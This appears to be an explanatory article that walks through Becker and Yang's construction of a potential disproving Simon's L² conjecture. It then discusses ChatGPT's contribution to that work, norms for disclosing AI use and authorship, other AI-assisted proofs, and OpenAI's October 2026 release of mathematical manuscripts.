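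Over a quarter wavelength, a crest turns into a zero and a zero into a crest. More precisely, if the wave has value u and slope u′ at the start of a strip with wave number k, it has value u′/k and slope −ku at the end. Two starting positions are enough to see what happens:

- Start with value 1 and slope 0. After the first strip the value is 0 and the slope is −√2. After the second, the value is −√2 and the slope is 0. One period has multiplied the wave by −√2.
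- Start with value 0 and slope 1. After the first strip the value is 1/√2 and the slope is 0. After the second, the value is 0 and the slope is −1/√2. One period has multiplied the wave by −1/√2.

One of these two solutions grows and the other shrinks. Every solution at energy 2 is a combination of them, so no wave travels through the pattern at constant strength. In a pattern that goes on forever, only the shrinking solution stays bounded, and its probability density halves with each period. After 20 periods, a length of about 54, less than a millionth of the density remains. By contrast, a uniform plateau of height 1 would only slow the particle down.

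Energy 2 lies in a spectral gap of the pattern, a range of energies at which no wave can travel through it. Each step reflects waves only weakly, but with this spacing the reflected waves all come back in phase and reinforce each other. Some laser mirrors work the same way, using quarter-wavelength layers of two transparent materials.

The argument works for any energy E above 1 if the strip lengths are chosen to fit E. Each period multiplies the wave's amplitude by k₁/k₀ = √(1 − 1/E). At energy 100 this factor is 0.995, a loss of only half a percent, so a useful barrier has to be much thicker. Each pattern also reflects a small range of energies around the one it fits, even after Becker and Yang round off the steps to make V smooth. Finitely many patterns therefore cover all energies from 2 up to any chosen maximum.

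The barrier consists of these patterns one behind another, starting with the solid piece. A wave may grow while it crosses patterns meant for other energies. Becker and Yang therefore make each pattern longer than the one before, by a factor large enough that the decay in the pattern meant for the wave's energy outweighs any earlier growth. The total thickness is A^(1/16), and the part of the wave that leaks through is exponentially small in that thickness.

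The barriers' thickness grows without limit from annulus to annulus, so any energy ceiling can eventually be allowed. Becker and Yang raise the ceiling slowly enough that the estimates always hold. In each annulus they treat only energies above R^(−1/4), but this lower limit tends to zero. Every positive energy is therefore in range for all but finitely many annuli. Raising the ceiling doesn't increase the bound on the barriers' contribution to Simon's integral, because their height never exceeds 3 and their thickness depends only on A.

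### Joining the reflected wave to the inside

The barrier turns the wave around and sends it back through the lens, which spreads the channels out again into a smooth incoming wave. At r = R, this wave must match the value and slope of a free wave in the empty region inside, and Becker and Yang show that it does. For each relevant angular pattern, the reflected wave at R is an outgoing free wave plus ρ times an incoming one, where ρ is a complex number of absolute value 1, so the two parts are equally strong.

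The returning wave crosses the center, goes out again and comes back again. Suppose a source in the disk sends out a wave of amplitude s, and let τ be the total outgoing amplitude once all the returning waves are included. One round trip multiplies the amplitude by a number of the form jρ, where j is the change of phase from crossing the center. So τ = s + jρτ, which gives

τ = s/(1 − jρ).

If jρ is very close to 1, the round trips reinforce each other and τ becomes huge. The annulus then behaves like a resonating cavity. To control this, Becker and Yang look at the disk of radius 3R with the wave held at zero on its edge, and exclude all energies within a tiny distance R^(−L) of an eigenvalue of that problem. Below a fixed ceiling there are at most about R² eigenvalues, so the excluded energies have a total length of at most about R^(2−L). They can choose L as large as they like to shrink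 this length.

At all other energies in the annulus's range, any source inside the disk of radius b has a wave that solves the equation up to an error smaller than a chosen power of 1/R and is exactly zero beyond 9R/4. In empty space, the outgoing wave from a typical source extends infinitely far. Becker and Yang add one more small potential, then use the confined waves from all the annuli to show that the spectrum is pure point.

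The earlier annuli all lie inside the disk of radius b, so the proof can treat their effect as part of the source. Any part of the wave that gets past one annulus, because of an exceptional energy or a small error, reaches the next one.

The spectrum is still [0, ∞). The empty regions between annuli become wide enough to hold gradually fading free waves of every energy from 0 upward, which puts all those energies in the spectrum. V is never negative, so the spectrum contains nothing below 0.

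### The budget

The weighted integral of V² over one annulus has two parts, one from the lens and one from the barriers. In the lens, V² is of order (M²a/R²)². The lens has thickness R, and the integral of a² over t is of order A, so the lens contributes about M⁴A/R³. With R = A^(3/2) and M = A^(25/32), this is A^(−3/8). The barriers have bounded height and thickness A^(1/16), and they cover a share of the directions of order A^(−3/8), so their contribution is of order A^(1/16) · A^(−3/8) = A^(−5/16).

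Both exponents are negative, so each annulus adds less to the integral in Simon's condition than the one before. The next disk has radius 3R, or about 3b³, so these contributions shrink extremely fast. The table starts from b = 100 and leaves out all constant factors. Its last column gives the contribution from barriers of the same thickness in every direction.

| b | A | R | Lens, A^(−3/8) | Barriers, A^(−5/16) | Full ring, A^(1/16) |
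|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 0.032 | 0.056 | 1.8 |
| 3 × 10⁶ | 9 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.000014 | 0.000090 | 6.5 |
| 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10³⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁵⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 310 |

Each entry for the barriers is about half the cube of the one above it, so the first annulus contributes nearly all of the total, even though there are infinitely many others. The contribution from full rings would grow with each stage.

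The first row only illustrates the trend. At b = 100 a barrier would be 1.8 units thick, but in the proof the smooth transition from one pattern to the next already takes 2 units, so the construction has to begin at a much larger b. Starting at a larger b also reduces the cost of the first annulus and therefore the total cost, which Becker and Yang can make smaller than any given positive number.

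The same calculation shows where the limit σ < 1/3 comes from. For positive σ, both costs gain a factor of R^σ. Write R = A^p, with p still to be chosen. Apart from small safety margins, the cost of the lens is then A^(1 − p(1−σ)) and that of the barriers is A^(pσ − 1/2). Increasing p lowers the first cost but raises the second. Both exponents are negative only if p lies between 1/(1 − σ) and 1/(2σ). At σ = 1/3 these bounds meet at 3/2, the value of p that Becker and Yang use throughout. The limit therefore comes from this particular balance of lens and barriers, and the theorem leaves open what happens at σ = 1/3 and above.

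The theorem allows V to be as low as one likes, which seems to conflict with barriers of height 3. Becker and Yang resolve this by stretching the finished potential, replacing V(x) with cV(√c x) for a small positive number c. This multiplies the height and every energy in the spectrum by c, and the cost by c^(3/2). With c = 1/100, distances become 10 times longer, the height falls to a hundredth and the cost to a thousandth, and a particle that had energy 2 now has energy 0.02. Since the original potential traps particles at every positive energy, so does the stretched one.

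## From trapped waves to a spectrum made only of eigenvalues

### Why reflection does not settle the matter

Each annulus reflects almost all of the wave that reaches it, but a particle that keeps turning back isn't necessarily confined. Pearson's bumps on a line, which shrink more slowly, also turn a particle back again and again, yet their spectrum is singular continuous rather than pure point.

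The estimates for the annuli don't distinguish between these cases. At each annulus, Becker and Yang have to exclude a small set of energies, near which the trapped wave resonates. With infinitely many annuli, they can at best prove a statement about almost every energy. Such a statement can rule out absolutely continuous spectrum, which has a density and so cannot fit into a set of length zero. It can't rule out singular continuous spectrum or eigenvalues, because both fit into such a set.

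Becker and Yang deal with this in their Proposition 2.1, which turns confined approximate waves into pure point spectrum by adding one small potential, t⟨x⟩^(−2Q). Here ⟨x⟩ stands for √(1 + |x|²), t is the strength of the added potential, and Q is a large number that makes it fade quickly. The proposition applies in any dimension d from 2 upward to any bounded, nonnegative potentials V₁, V₂, … on separate annuli, whether or not they involve lenses or channels. It requires that each annulus confine waves well enough and that the radii R₁, R₂, … not grow too fast, meaning that each radius is at most a constant times the pth power of the one before.

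### From one annulus to the whole space

The argument starts with the planar construction, which gives a confined approximate wave u for every source f inside the disk of radius b_j. This wave solves (−Δ + V_j − λ)u = f with an error of at most a constant times R_j^(−β) relative to the size of f, where the size of a function is the square root of the integral of its square. Here β measures accuracy, not decay. The equation includes only the jth annulus and none of the earlier ones.

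To turn approximate waves into exact ones, the proof returns to the disk of radius 3R_j with the wave held at zero on its edge. The operator there has separate eigenvalues E₁, E₂, …, and expanding the source in eigenfunctions and dividing the nth coefficient by Eₙ − λ solves the equation. If λ is at least δ from every eigenvalue, the solution is at most 1/δ times as large as the source.

Becker and Yang therefore discard every energy within R_j^(−α) of an eigenvalue, as they did when joining the reflected wave to the inside. This time they do so for both the operator with V_j alone and the one with all annuli up to the jth. In d dimensions, the energies discarded for the jth annulus have a total length of at most about R_j^(d−α). If α is greater than d, the lengths for all the annuli have a finite sum, because each radius is at least ten times the previous one.

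By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, almost every energy is good from some annulus onward. For every n, any energy that falls into infinitely many of the discarded sets must lie in at least one set from the nth onward. The combined length of those sets tends to zero as n grows, so the set of all such energies has length zero. The starting annulus depends on the energy, and the proof needs no common bound.

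For a good energy λ and a source of size 1, the exact solution on the disk with V_j alone differs from the approximate wave only by the response to the error. Beyond 9R_j/4 the approximate wave is zero, so the exact solution equals that response, which has size at most about R_j^(α−β). The proof then restores the earlier annuli by treating their effect as part of the source. This may enlarge the source by a factor of R_j^α, so the bound near the edge becomes R_j^(2α−β).

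Next the proof cuts the wave off smoothly before the edge, which gives a function on all of space. The cutoff takes place gradually over a distance proportional to R_j and leaves an error of at most about R_j^(2α−β−1). On the next disk, the solution changes by the response to this error. That disk can amplify it by R_(j+1)^α, which is at most about R_j^(pα). The total change is then at most about R_j^((p+2)α−β−1), and the exponent is negative when

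β + 1 > (p + 2)α.

Under this condition the changes have a finite sum, and the solutions converge to a square-integrable wave that solves the equation exactly on the whole space. A typical source in an empty plane has no such solution. Its outgoing wave falls off like 1/√r, so the integral of its square over a disk grows in proportion to the disk's radius.

### A bound for sources everywhere

The solution can still be very large if the source is far out. A source in the disk of radius b_m may produce a wave about R_m^α times its own size, and R_m has no upper limit. The proof therefore multiplies every source by ⟨x⟩^(−Q). On the part of the source between b_(m−1) and b_m, this weight is at most b_(m−1)^(−Q). Two growth steps separate b_(m−1) from R_m, so R_m is at most about b_(m−1)^(p²), and the response to that part is at most about b_(m−1)^(p²α−Q). If Q is greater than p²α, the responses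 to all the parts add up to a finite wave.

Write H for the operator with all the annuli in place. At almost every energy λ, there is now a bounded operator F such that (H − λ)Ff = ⟨x⟩^(−Q) f for every square-integrable f. It follows that

(H − λ − iη)^(−1) ⟨x⟩^(−Q)

stays bounded as the positive number η shrinks to zero. The small imaginary part iη is there because H − λ itself may have no bounded inverse.

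This bound is enough to disprove Simon's conjecture. For a state φ, the density of the absolutely continuous part at almost every energy λ is the limit, as η tends to zero, of η/π times the squared size of (H − λ − iη)^(−1)φ. Fischer, Leschke and Müller (2000) used this identity in *Spectral Localization by Gaussian Random Potentials in Multi-Dimensional Continuous Space* to exclude absolutely continuous spectrum for random potentials. Here the size stays bounded for every state of the form ⟨x⟩^(−Q)f, so the density is zero for these states, which come arbitrarily close to every other state. The lenses and barriers alone therefore remove the absolutely continuous spectrum, and Becker and Yang need the extra potential only for the stronger claim that eigenfunctions span the whole space.

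### Spectral averaging

The extra potential works because changing its strength moves the energies. In the simplest case, a system has a single state with energy E, and adding a constant t raises the energy to E + t. As t varies, the energy moves along the line at a steady rate, so a fixed set of energies of length zero contains E + t only for a set of strengths t of length zero.

A Schrödinger operator has infinitely many states, and the extra potential affects some much more than others. But the potential is positive everywhere, so it pushes energies upward, and a version of the same statement still holds on average over t. The energies at which the weighted bound fails form a fixed set of length zero. Any singular continuous spectrum that remains after adding t⟨x⟩^(−2Q) must lie in that set, but for almost every t the set contains none, so the remaining spectrum is pure point.

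Jean-Michel Combes and Peter Hislop published a criterion of this type in 1994, and Becker and Yang use it in the form given by Fischer, Leschke and Müller. Besides the weighted bound, the criterion requires that the extra potential affect every state, which it does because ⟨x⟩^(−2Q) is nowhere zero. It also requires a compactness property, roughly that finitely many states account for nearly all of the weighted inverse, and this holds because ⟨x⟩^(−Q) fades at large distances. The criterion then gives pure point spectrum for almost every t, with only finitely many independent eigenfunctions for each eigenvalue. Fischer, Leschke and Müller trace their version partly to work by Barry Simon and Thomas Wolff, so the disproof of Simon's conjecture uses a method he helped develop.

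In a random potential, the strength is random, and "almost every" becomes "with probability one". Becker and Yang's potential has no randomness, so they choose t themselves, and they can make it as small as they like because the excluded values have total length zero. The proof does not identify a particular value that works. It also leaves open whether t = 0 works, so the potential without the extra term might still have some singular continuous spectrum.

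### The exponents in the plane

In the planar construction, each new radius is about 27 times the cube of the previous one, so p = 3. Becker and Yang choose α = 3, which exceeds the dimension, 2. The accuracy condition becomes β + 1 > (3 + 2) · 3 = 15, and the weight condition becomes Q > 3² · 3 = 27. The extra potential therefore decays faster than 1/|x|⁵⁴, and its contribution to the integral in Simon's condition is finite and shrinks with t.

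The bounds of 15 and 27 could be lowered. Any α above 2 would work, and with α close to 2 they fall to just above 10 and 18. There was no need to minimize them, because repeatedly correcting the waves in the lens makes the error smaller than any chosen power of 1/R.

An example shows why the proof needs such accuracy. If β = 15 and R = 10⁶, the error after the cutoff is 10⁻⁶⁰, ignoring constant factors. The next radius is 2.7 × 10¹⁹, and the next disk can amplify errors by the cube of that, about 2 × 10⁵⁸. So the error can change the solution by 0.02. One stage later, the largest possible change is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

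### One potential for all energies

So far the argument covers only a bounded range of energies, because each barrier consists of finitely many patterns. For every whole number k, the estimates hold for energies up to k once the disk radius b exceeds some threshold T_k. Becker and Yang don't calculate these thresholds, which may be very large. At each stage they build the barriers for the largest k for which b already exceeds T_k. This k may stay at 1 for many annuli before it rises to 2, but b grows without bound, so it eventually passes every threshold.

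For any range of positive energies, such as 1/10 to 10, all but finitely many annuli work for the whole range. The proof counts every energy in the range as bad for the others, because finitely many sets don't affect the Borel–Cantelli argument. Spectral averaging then gives pure point spectrum in this range for almost every t. Repeating this for the ranges from 1/2 to 2, from 1/3 to 3 and so on excludes a set of strengths t of length zero each time. The union of these countably many sets also has length zero, so for almost every t the spectrum is pure point at all positive energies.

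The value 0 needs a separate check because it belongs to none of these ranges. Since V is never negative, an eigenfunction with energy 0 would have no kinetic energy and so would be constant, but the only square-integrable constant is zero. Every eigenvalue is therefore positive, and because the spectrum is [0, ∞), the eigenvalues are dense in that half-line.

### Three dimensions

The first idea for three dimensions is to extend the planar potential unchanged along a third axis, z. This increases Simon's integral surprisingly little. The weight is now 1/|x|², and integrating over z gives exactly π times the planar integral. But the particle can still escape along the z-axis because nothing confines it in that direction.

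Becker and Yang block the axis with pairs of disk-shaped barriers at z = Z and z = −Z, again made of a solid piece and periodic patterns. The planar potential already keeps the wave near the axis, so a disk somewhat wider than the region where the wave is trapped is enough. A barrier that filled the whole plane z = Z would make Simon's integral infinite, because the integral of 1/(ρ² + Z²) over a plane, with ρ the distance from the axis, diverges logarithmically.

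For a source within distance b of the origin, the construction traps the wave sideways at a planar radius S between b¹⁰ and about b³⁰, and places the disks at Z = b⁴⁰. The disks have full strength out to 3S from the axis and end at 4S. Their thickness is at most (log Z)². For b = 100, Z is 10⁸⁰ and the maximum thickness is about 34,000. Each pair of disks adds at most about (log Z)²/√Z to Simon's integral, so the total contribution is finite.

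The energy now splits between motion across the axis and motion along it. If most of it goes into motion along the axis, the energy left for the plane can be close to zero or, in the equations, even negative, and the planar estimates don't cover energies that low. A separate lemma shows that the lens alone is enough to stop the wave at these energies. Near the lens's outer edge, the lowest energy a wave can have across the wells is far above the energy available, so the wave dies out before it gets through.

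With both directions closed, Becker and Yang apply Proposition 2.1 again. Because of the distance from b to b⁴⁰, p must increase to 40, and the other exponents increase too.

| Condition | What it secures | Plane (p = 3, α = 3) | Space (p = 40, α = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α > d | Discarded energies have finite total length | 3 > 2 | 3.5 > 3 |
| β + 1 > (p + 2)α | Solutions at successive radii converge | β + 1 > 15 | 151 > 147 |
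| Q > p²α | Distant sources give finite waves | Q > 27 | 6000 > 5600 |

With Q = 6000, the extra potential in three dimensions falls off like 1/|x|¹²⁰⁰⁰.

### Every higher dimension

Four dimensions need no new construction. Becker and Yang split the coordinates into two pairs and add a planar potential for each pair:

V(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = V₂(x₁, x₂) + V₂(x₃, x₄).

The two pairs don't affect each other. If one planar operator has an eigenfunction ψ with energy E and the other has φ with energy E′, the product ψ(x₁, x₂)φ(x₃, x₄) is an eigenfunction with energy E + E′. Since the eigenfunctions span each factor's space, their products span the combined space, so the combined operator, called a tensor sum, has no continuous spectrum.

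Every dimension from 2 upward is a sum of twos with at most one three. For example, 5 = 2 + 3, 6 = 2 + 2 + 2, and 7 = 2 + 2 + 3. The disks are necessary because dimension 3 can't be handled as 2 + 1. A potential that depends on z alone makes Simon's integral infinite, as the full-plane barrier does.

### What remains open

The disks would allow any additional weight |x|^σ with σ below 1/2, so the theorem's limit of 1/3 comes from the planar part alone. If σ is greater than 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that a finite weighted integral of V² makes the integral of |V(x)|/|x|^(d−1) finite away from the origin. A theorem in Denisov's survey then shows that the absolutely continuous spectrum is preserved when the potential is nonnegative. This leaves the range from σ = 1/3 to σ = 1 undecided for potentials of the kind that Becker and Yang use. For potentials that change sign, a companion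 theorem gives the same conclusion above σ = 1, but only for almost every multiple λV of the potential.

The larger gap concerns potentials that weaken in every direction. Barry Simon's narrower question of 2019 requires them to decay faster than 1/√r, but the barriers keep the same height at every distance, and one can't simply lower them that fast. As with the full rings, turning back half of the particles at every energy between 1 and 2 requires an integral of V² along the ray of at least 1.07. If |V| is at most 1/r^0.6, the integral along a ray beyond radius R is at most 5/R^0.2, which drops below 1.07 at a radius of about 2,200. Farther out, no barrier on a single ray can turn back half of the particles at all of these energies. The argument is rough, because waves also move sideways, but it suggests that a counterexample with this kind of decay would need a different mechanism.

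Barriers whose heights fall to zero more slowly look less hopeless. A barrier of height h must be at least 1.07/h² thick, so halving the height quadruples the minimum thickness, which need not increase the barrier's contribution to the integral in Simon's condition. Becker and Yang don't try such barriers, and their theorem leaves open whether a potential can satisfy Simon's condition, tend to zero in every direction and still have no absolutely continuous spectrum.

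The positive theorems for oscillating potentials still stand. One of them, in Denisov's survey, applies Simon's condition to a vector field instead of to V itself. In three dimensions, suppose V is the divergence of a smooth vector field Q, Q and its first derivatives are bounded, and the integral of |Q|²/(1 + |x|²) is finite. Then for almost every λ, the Schrödinger operator with potential λV has absolutely continuous spectrum at all positive energies. A search for a replacement conjecture could start from conditions like this, which limit how much is left after the positive and negative parts of V cancel.

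By early December 2026 there was apparently no follow-up paper, Lean version or correction, and no public response from Barry Simon, Denisov, Safronov or Killip. Krejčiřík and Lotoreichik (2026) disproved another conjecture about Schrödinger operators in November, in *On Schrödinger operators with subordinated complex potentials*, but their result concerns complex-valued potentials and does not build on Becker and Yang's work.

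## What ChatGPT did and what the two authors did

At the end of their introduction, Becker and Yang describe how they worked with ChatGPT. This is apparently the only first-hand account. The passages that credit ChatGPT are probably reliable, because mathematicians seldom gain by giving away credit for their own ideas.

### From an untouched problem to a finished theorem

Becker and Yang chose the problem themselves, from the few on Barry Simon's list that OpenAI had left alone, and they suspected that the conjecture was false. Their suspicion mattered because Simon had asked for a proof, and nearly all the published partial results supported the conjecture. A model given the problem as he worded it would have tried to prove a false statement.

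OpenAI's omission is harder to interpret. If its internal model tried the conjecture and failed, two specialists with ChatGPT got further than a possibly stronger model did without them. That comparison doesn't apply if OpenAI never tried the conjecture.

In discussion with ChatGPT, Becker and Yang then found a construction that removes the absolutely continuous spectrum from a bounded interval of energies. This was enough to disprove the conjecture, which allows no such interval. The rest of the work strengthened the theorem.

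The two authors then conjectured that some continuous spectrum must always remain. This was a sensible guess, because the annuli alone don't rule out singular continuous spectrum, and the fastest particles might always have got through the barriers.

ChatGPT refuted the guess. It adjusted the parameters of the construction, used spectral averaging, and then extended the result from the bounded interval to the full spectrum. Spectral averaging was decades old, so ChatGPT's contribution was to apply a known tool to a potential for which two specialists had expected the opposite outcome.

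Becker and Yang rewrote the argument, used ChatGPT again for editing, and took responsibility for the content. They also connected the proof to earlier work. Their 21 references include Combes and Hislop's paper and two works from 2002 and 2003 on adiabatic methods, the kind of reasoning behind the lens.

### Whether ChatGPT solved the problem

36Kr's headline and a phrase in Becker and Yang's abstract each leave out about half of what happened. 36Kr credited ChatGPT in its headline with solving the problem. Becker and Yang write in their abstract that they constructed the potential "with LLM-assistance", meaning with help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

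The headline fits the later extension best, because ChatGPT found that argument against its users' expectations, so they can't have given it the answer. It fits the original construction less well, because that came out of a discussion and no outsider can tell who suggested what. It is wrong about the rest of the work, since Becker and Yang picked the question, guessed correctly that the conjecture was false, checked the proof and wrote the paper.

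The headline "ChatGPT solves Simon's conjecture" also gives ChatGPT sole credit for a disproof it produced jointly with the two authors. ChatGPT did its most independent work later, when it strengthened that result largely alone, and the headline doesn't mention this.

Checking was probably more work than either phrase suggests. A language model can present a wrong argument as fluently as a correct one, so someone has to go through the steps to tell which it is. Because this proof has no Lean version, readers depend on the authors' care until other specialists have studied it. Becker and Yang had an advantage in checking the extension because they had believed the opposite, and people tend to look harder for mistakes in an argument that contradicts them.

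### What the disclosure leaves out

Becker and Yang don't name the version of the model, and they give no prompts or transcripts. By early December 2026 they had apparently not published any of these elsewhere.

The gaps make it harder to judge what ChatGPT is capable of, though they don't affect whether the theorem is true, since a reader can check the proof without knowing where it came from. ChatGPT has run on many different models, so anyone trying to repeat the experiment would not know which one to use. The prompts would show whether the authors asked an open question or described the kind of potential they had in mind. The transcripts would show who first proposed the lens and how many constructions failed before one worked.

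Other researchers routinely named their models that fall. Shoma Hiraoka, Naoki Kitamura and their coauthors listed four models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026), a paper on computer networks, and stated that they had used them only for writing assistance. At the other extreme, a lone author directed five named models that produced the constructions, proofs, verification code and text for *Convex counterexamples to the Schiffer and Pompeiu conjectures* (2026), a paper about two conjectures that single out the ball among all shapes. The audit was also done with AI assistance.

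The closest match to Becker and Yang's first stage is *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026). Its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, then verified the correctness and originality of everything, including the references. They named the model but didn't describe how the discussions went. Becker and Yang didn't name the model but did describe the discussions, including that they had guessed wrong and the chatbot corrected them. Few researchers volunteer this, and such a history is more useful than the model's name to anyone asking about credit.

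### Two other collaborations

The work was divided differently in two results from November 2026. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight (length, for example) that connects every point of a network. An algorithm runs in linear time if doubling the size of the network at most roughly doubles the number of steps. A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices.

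Aaronson (2026) explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists already had a randomized linear-time algorithm. The best deterministic algorithm was slower than linear time by a factor that grows extremely slowly, and closing that gap had been a major open problem for decades. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that AI had "entirely generated" their main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They named the model as OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, run at a mixture of Ultra and Max effort settings. Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it. A headline crediting AI with solving this problem would be fair.

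Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, began with far more human direction. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model, Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's letter announcing the proof on 20 November. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the right analogous situation. After that, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

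The proof chains together copies of an operation called a theta lift. He says he was astonished, for example, when Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. For numbers up to a million, that would mean a thousand links. Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November, so the work took about six weeks.

| | Simon's L² conjecture | Minimum spanning trees | Riemann hypothesis |
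|---|---|---|---|
| Human direction | Choice of problem, suspicion that it was false, discussion | Minimal | Choice of approach and of the setting to study |
| Main ideas | Joint at first, later ChatGPT's | 6.2 Astra's | Alpöge's and Claude's, later mostly Claude's |
| Who or what checked the proof | Becker and Yang | Khanna, Putterman and Song | Lean and its community |
| Readable proof at release | Yes | Yes | No |

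Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Mowshowitz reports that the Lean community verified it. People can therefore be more certain of this proof than of Becker and Yang's, even though they understand it far less.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) treated that understanding as separate from correctness. He ranked three results, all with Lean versions, by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof about the equations of an ideal fluid, which Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written with heavy AI assistance. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof about the more realistic Navier–Stokes equations came second, because its general strategy was clear but the text still needed professional writing. The Riemann proof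 came last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.

Becker and Yang's paper ranks near the top by Tao's standard because they have rewritten the whole argument and can explain it. This is also the best argument for listing them as authors. The claim to authorship in the spanning tree paper also rests mainly on work its authors did after the ideas existed.

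### Rules on authorship and disclosure

Becker and Yang posted their paper on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics. In January 2023 arXiv announced that authors should not list AI language tools as co-authors and should report significant use of them, following the customs of their field. Everyone who signs a paper is fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced. Springer Nature, which publishes the journal *Nature*, adopted a similar authorship rule the same month because an author must be accountable for the work. ChatGPT could not have been a third author under such rules, regardless of how much of the proof it found.

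arXiv still permits authors to use AI as a tool in support of their research, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, confirmed on 1 October. What changed that day was the number of papers a person may submit. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives the limit as two a month in every field, and a rejected paper counts too. At that rate, one person would need thirty years to submit the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published five days later.

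Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use increasingly advanced AI. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, an increase driven partly by AI tools. The limit protects the volunteers who screen papers, but it doesn't show how much of a paper came from AI.

Journal publishers have also been revising their disclosure rules. Oxford University Press updated its guidelines in September after research found that many authors were unsure when to disclose AI use, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). arXiv's 2023 wording can lead to such uncertainty because it leaves the details to each field's customs, which were still forming in mathematics.

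In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently make detailed disclosures of AI use mandatory, and that academics should treat them as a serious part of research instead of a chore. He wrote all the text himself but discloses at the start that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, to recall words when he remembered only their definitions, and to help with the bibliography.

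A mandate would have required little of Becker and Yang, perhaps one more sentence with the model's name and settings. Providing transcripts would be a heavier burden, since weeks of discussion can run to hundreds of pages and may contain ideas that the authors still want to pursue. Either requirement would be hard to enforce because a finished proof reads the same whoever found it. An editor could require a disclosure but would usually have to trust the authors to make it accurate.

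## OpenAI's release of 6 October and the state of its manuscripts

Becker and Yang could explain in a few sentences how they had found their proof. An AI model wrote the manuscripts of the October release, so mathematicians have to rely on OpenAI to explain how those proofs were found. OpenAI reported in a notice of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that it had started training a new internal model on 28 August and that the model had since resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The release came less than six weeks after training began.

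### How the model produced the results

36Kr's figures for the release were about 4,000 problems attempted, three hours of computing for each result, and Lean proofs for 42 percent. All three come from OpenAI, but the last two are easy to misread.

The number of problems is the easiest figure to confirm. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the results into 372 families. The model therefore made some progress on about 9 percent of the problems. Not all of these results are complete solutions, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems, about 234, as fully solved and reports special cases for another 27 percent.

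OpenAI wrote that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a more powerful paid version of the chatbot. This presumably leaves out the more than 3,600 problems on which the model produced nothing worth publishing. If those took equally long, the average rises to about 32 hours per published result. That would still be cheap, since Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of this computing costs between $100 and $1,000, though they stress that the estimate is rough.

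OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

The 42 percent is a share of manuscripts, not of problems. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 out of 719 manuscripts, leaving 419 without a Lean proof. Since 42 percent of the 372 problems would be only 156, we can't work out from this percentage how many of the problems have a Lean proof.

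The release contained 722 manuscripts, of which 719 remained in the repository after three were withdrawn. Writers describing the release tend to use the first number, and those describing what remained use the second.

### What the manuscripts prove

The release covers most of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an online catalogue of part of the release, lists 103 families in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and neighboring fields alone. Some results are easy to state, such as one manuscript's proof that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colors.

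**The Unique Games Conjecture.** A unique game is a puzzle on a network. The player gives each point one label from a fixed set, and each link has a rule that matches every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because choosing a label for one point determines the labels of all the points connected to it. With ten labels, the player needs at most ten attempts.

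This method fails if even the best labeling violates a few rules. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is then extremely hard to tell good puzzles from hopeless ones. For example, given enough labels, no fast algorithm should distinguish puzzles in which 99 percent of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most 1 percent can, assuming, as is usual in this field, that P and NP, two famous classes of problems, are different. OpenAI's manuscript proves the conjecture for every such pair of percentages. The proof gives a fast way to turn any logical formula of a standard type into a puzzle, which is good if the formula can be true and hopeless if it cannot. A fast way to tell the puzzles apart would therefore also quickly determine whether a formula can be true, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

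The conjecture matters because many results follow from it. One concerns the Max-Cut problem, which is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more. The same family of manuscripts contains a direct proof of this limit that doesn't use the conjecture.

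**The quasi-Riemann hypothesis.** The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how evenly the primes are spread. The nontrivial zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges of this strip, which narrow farther from the real axis. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no nontrivial zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

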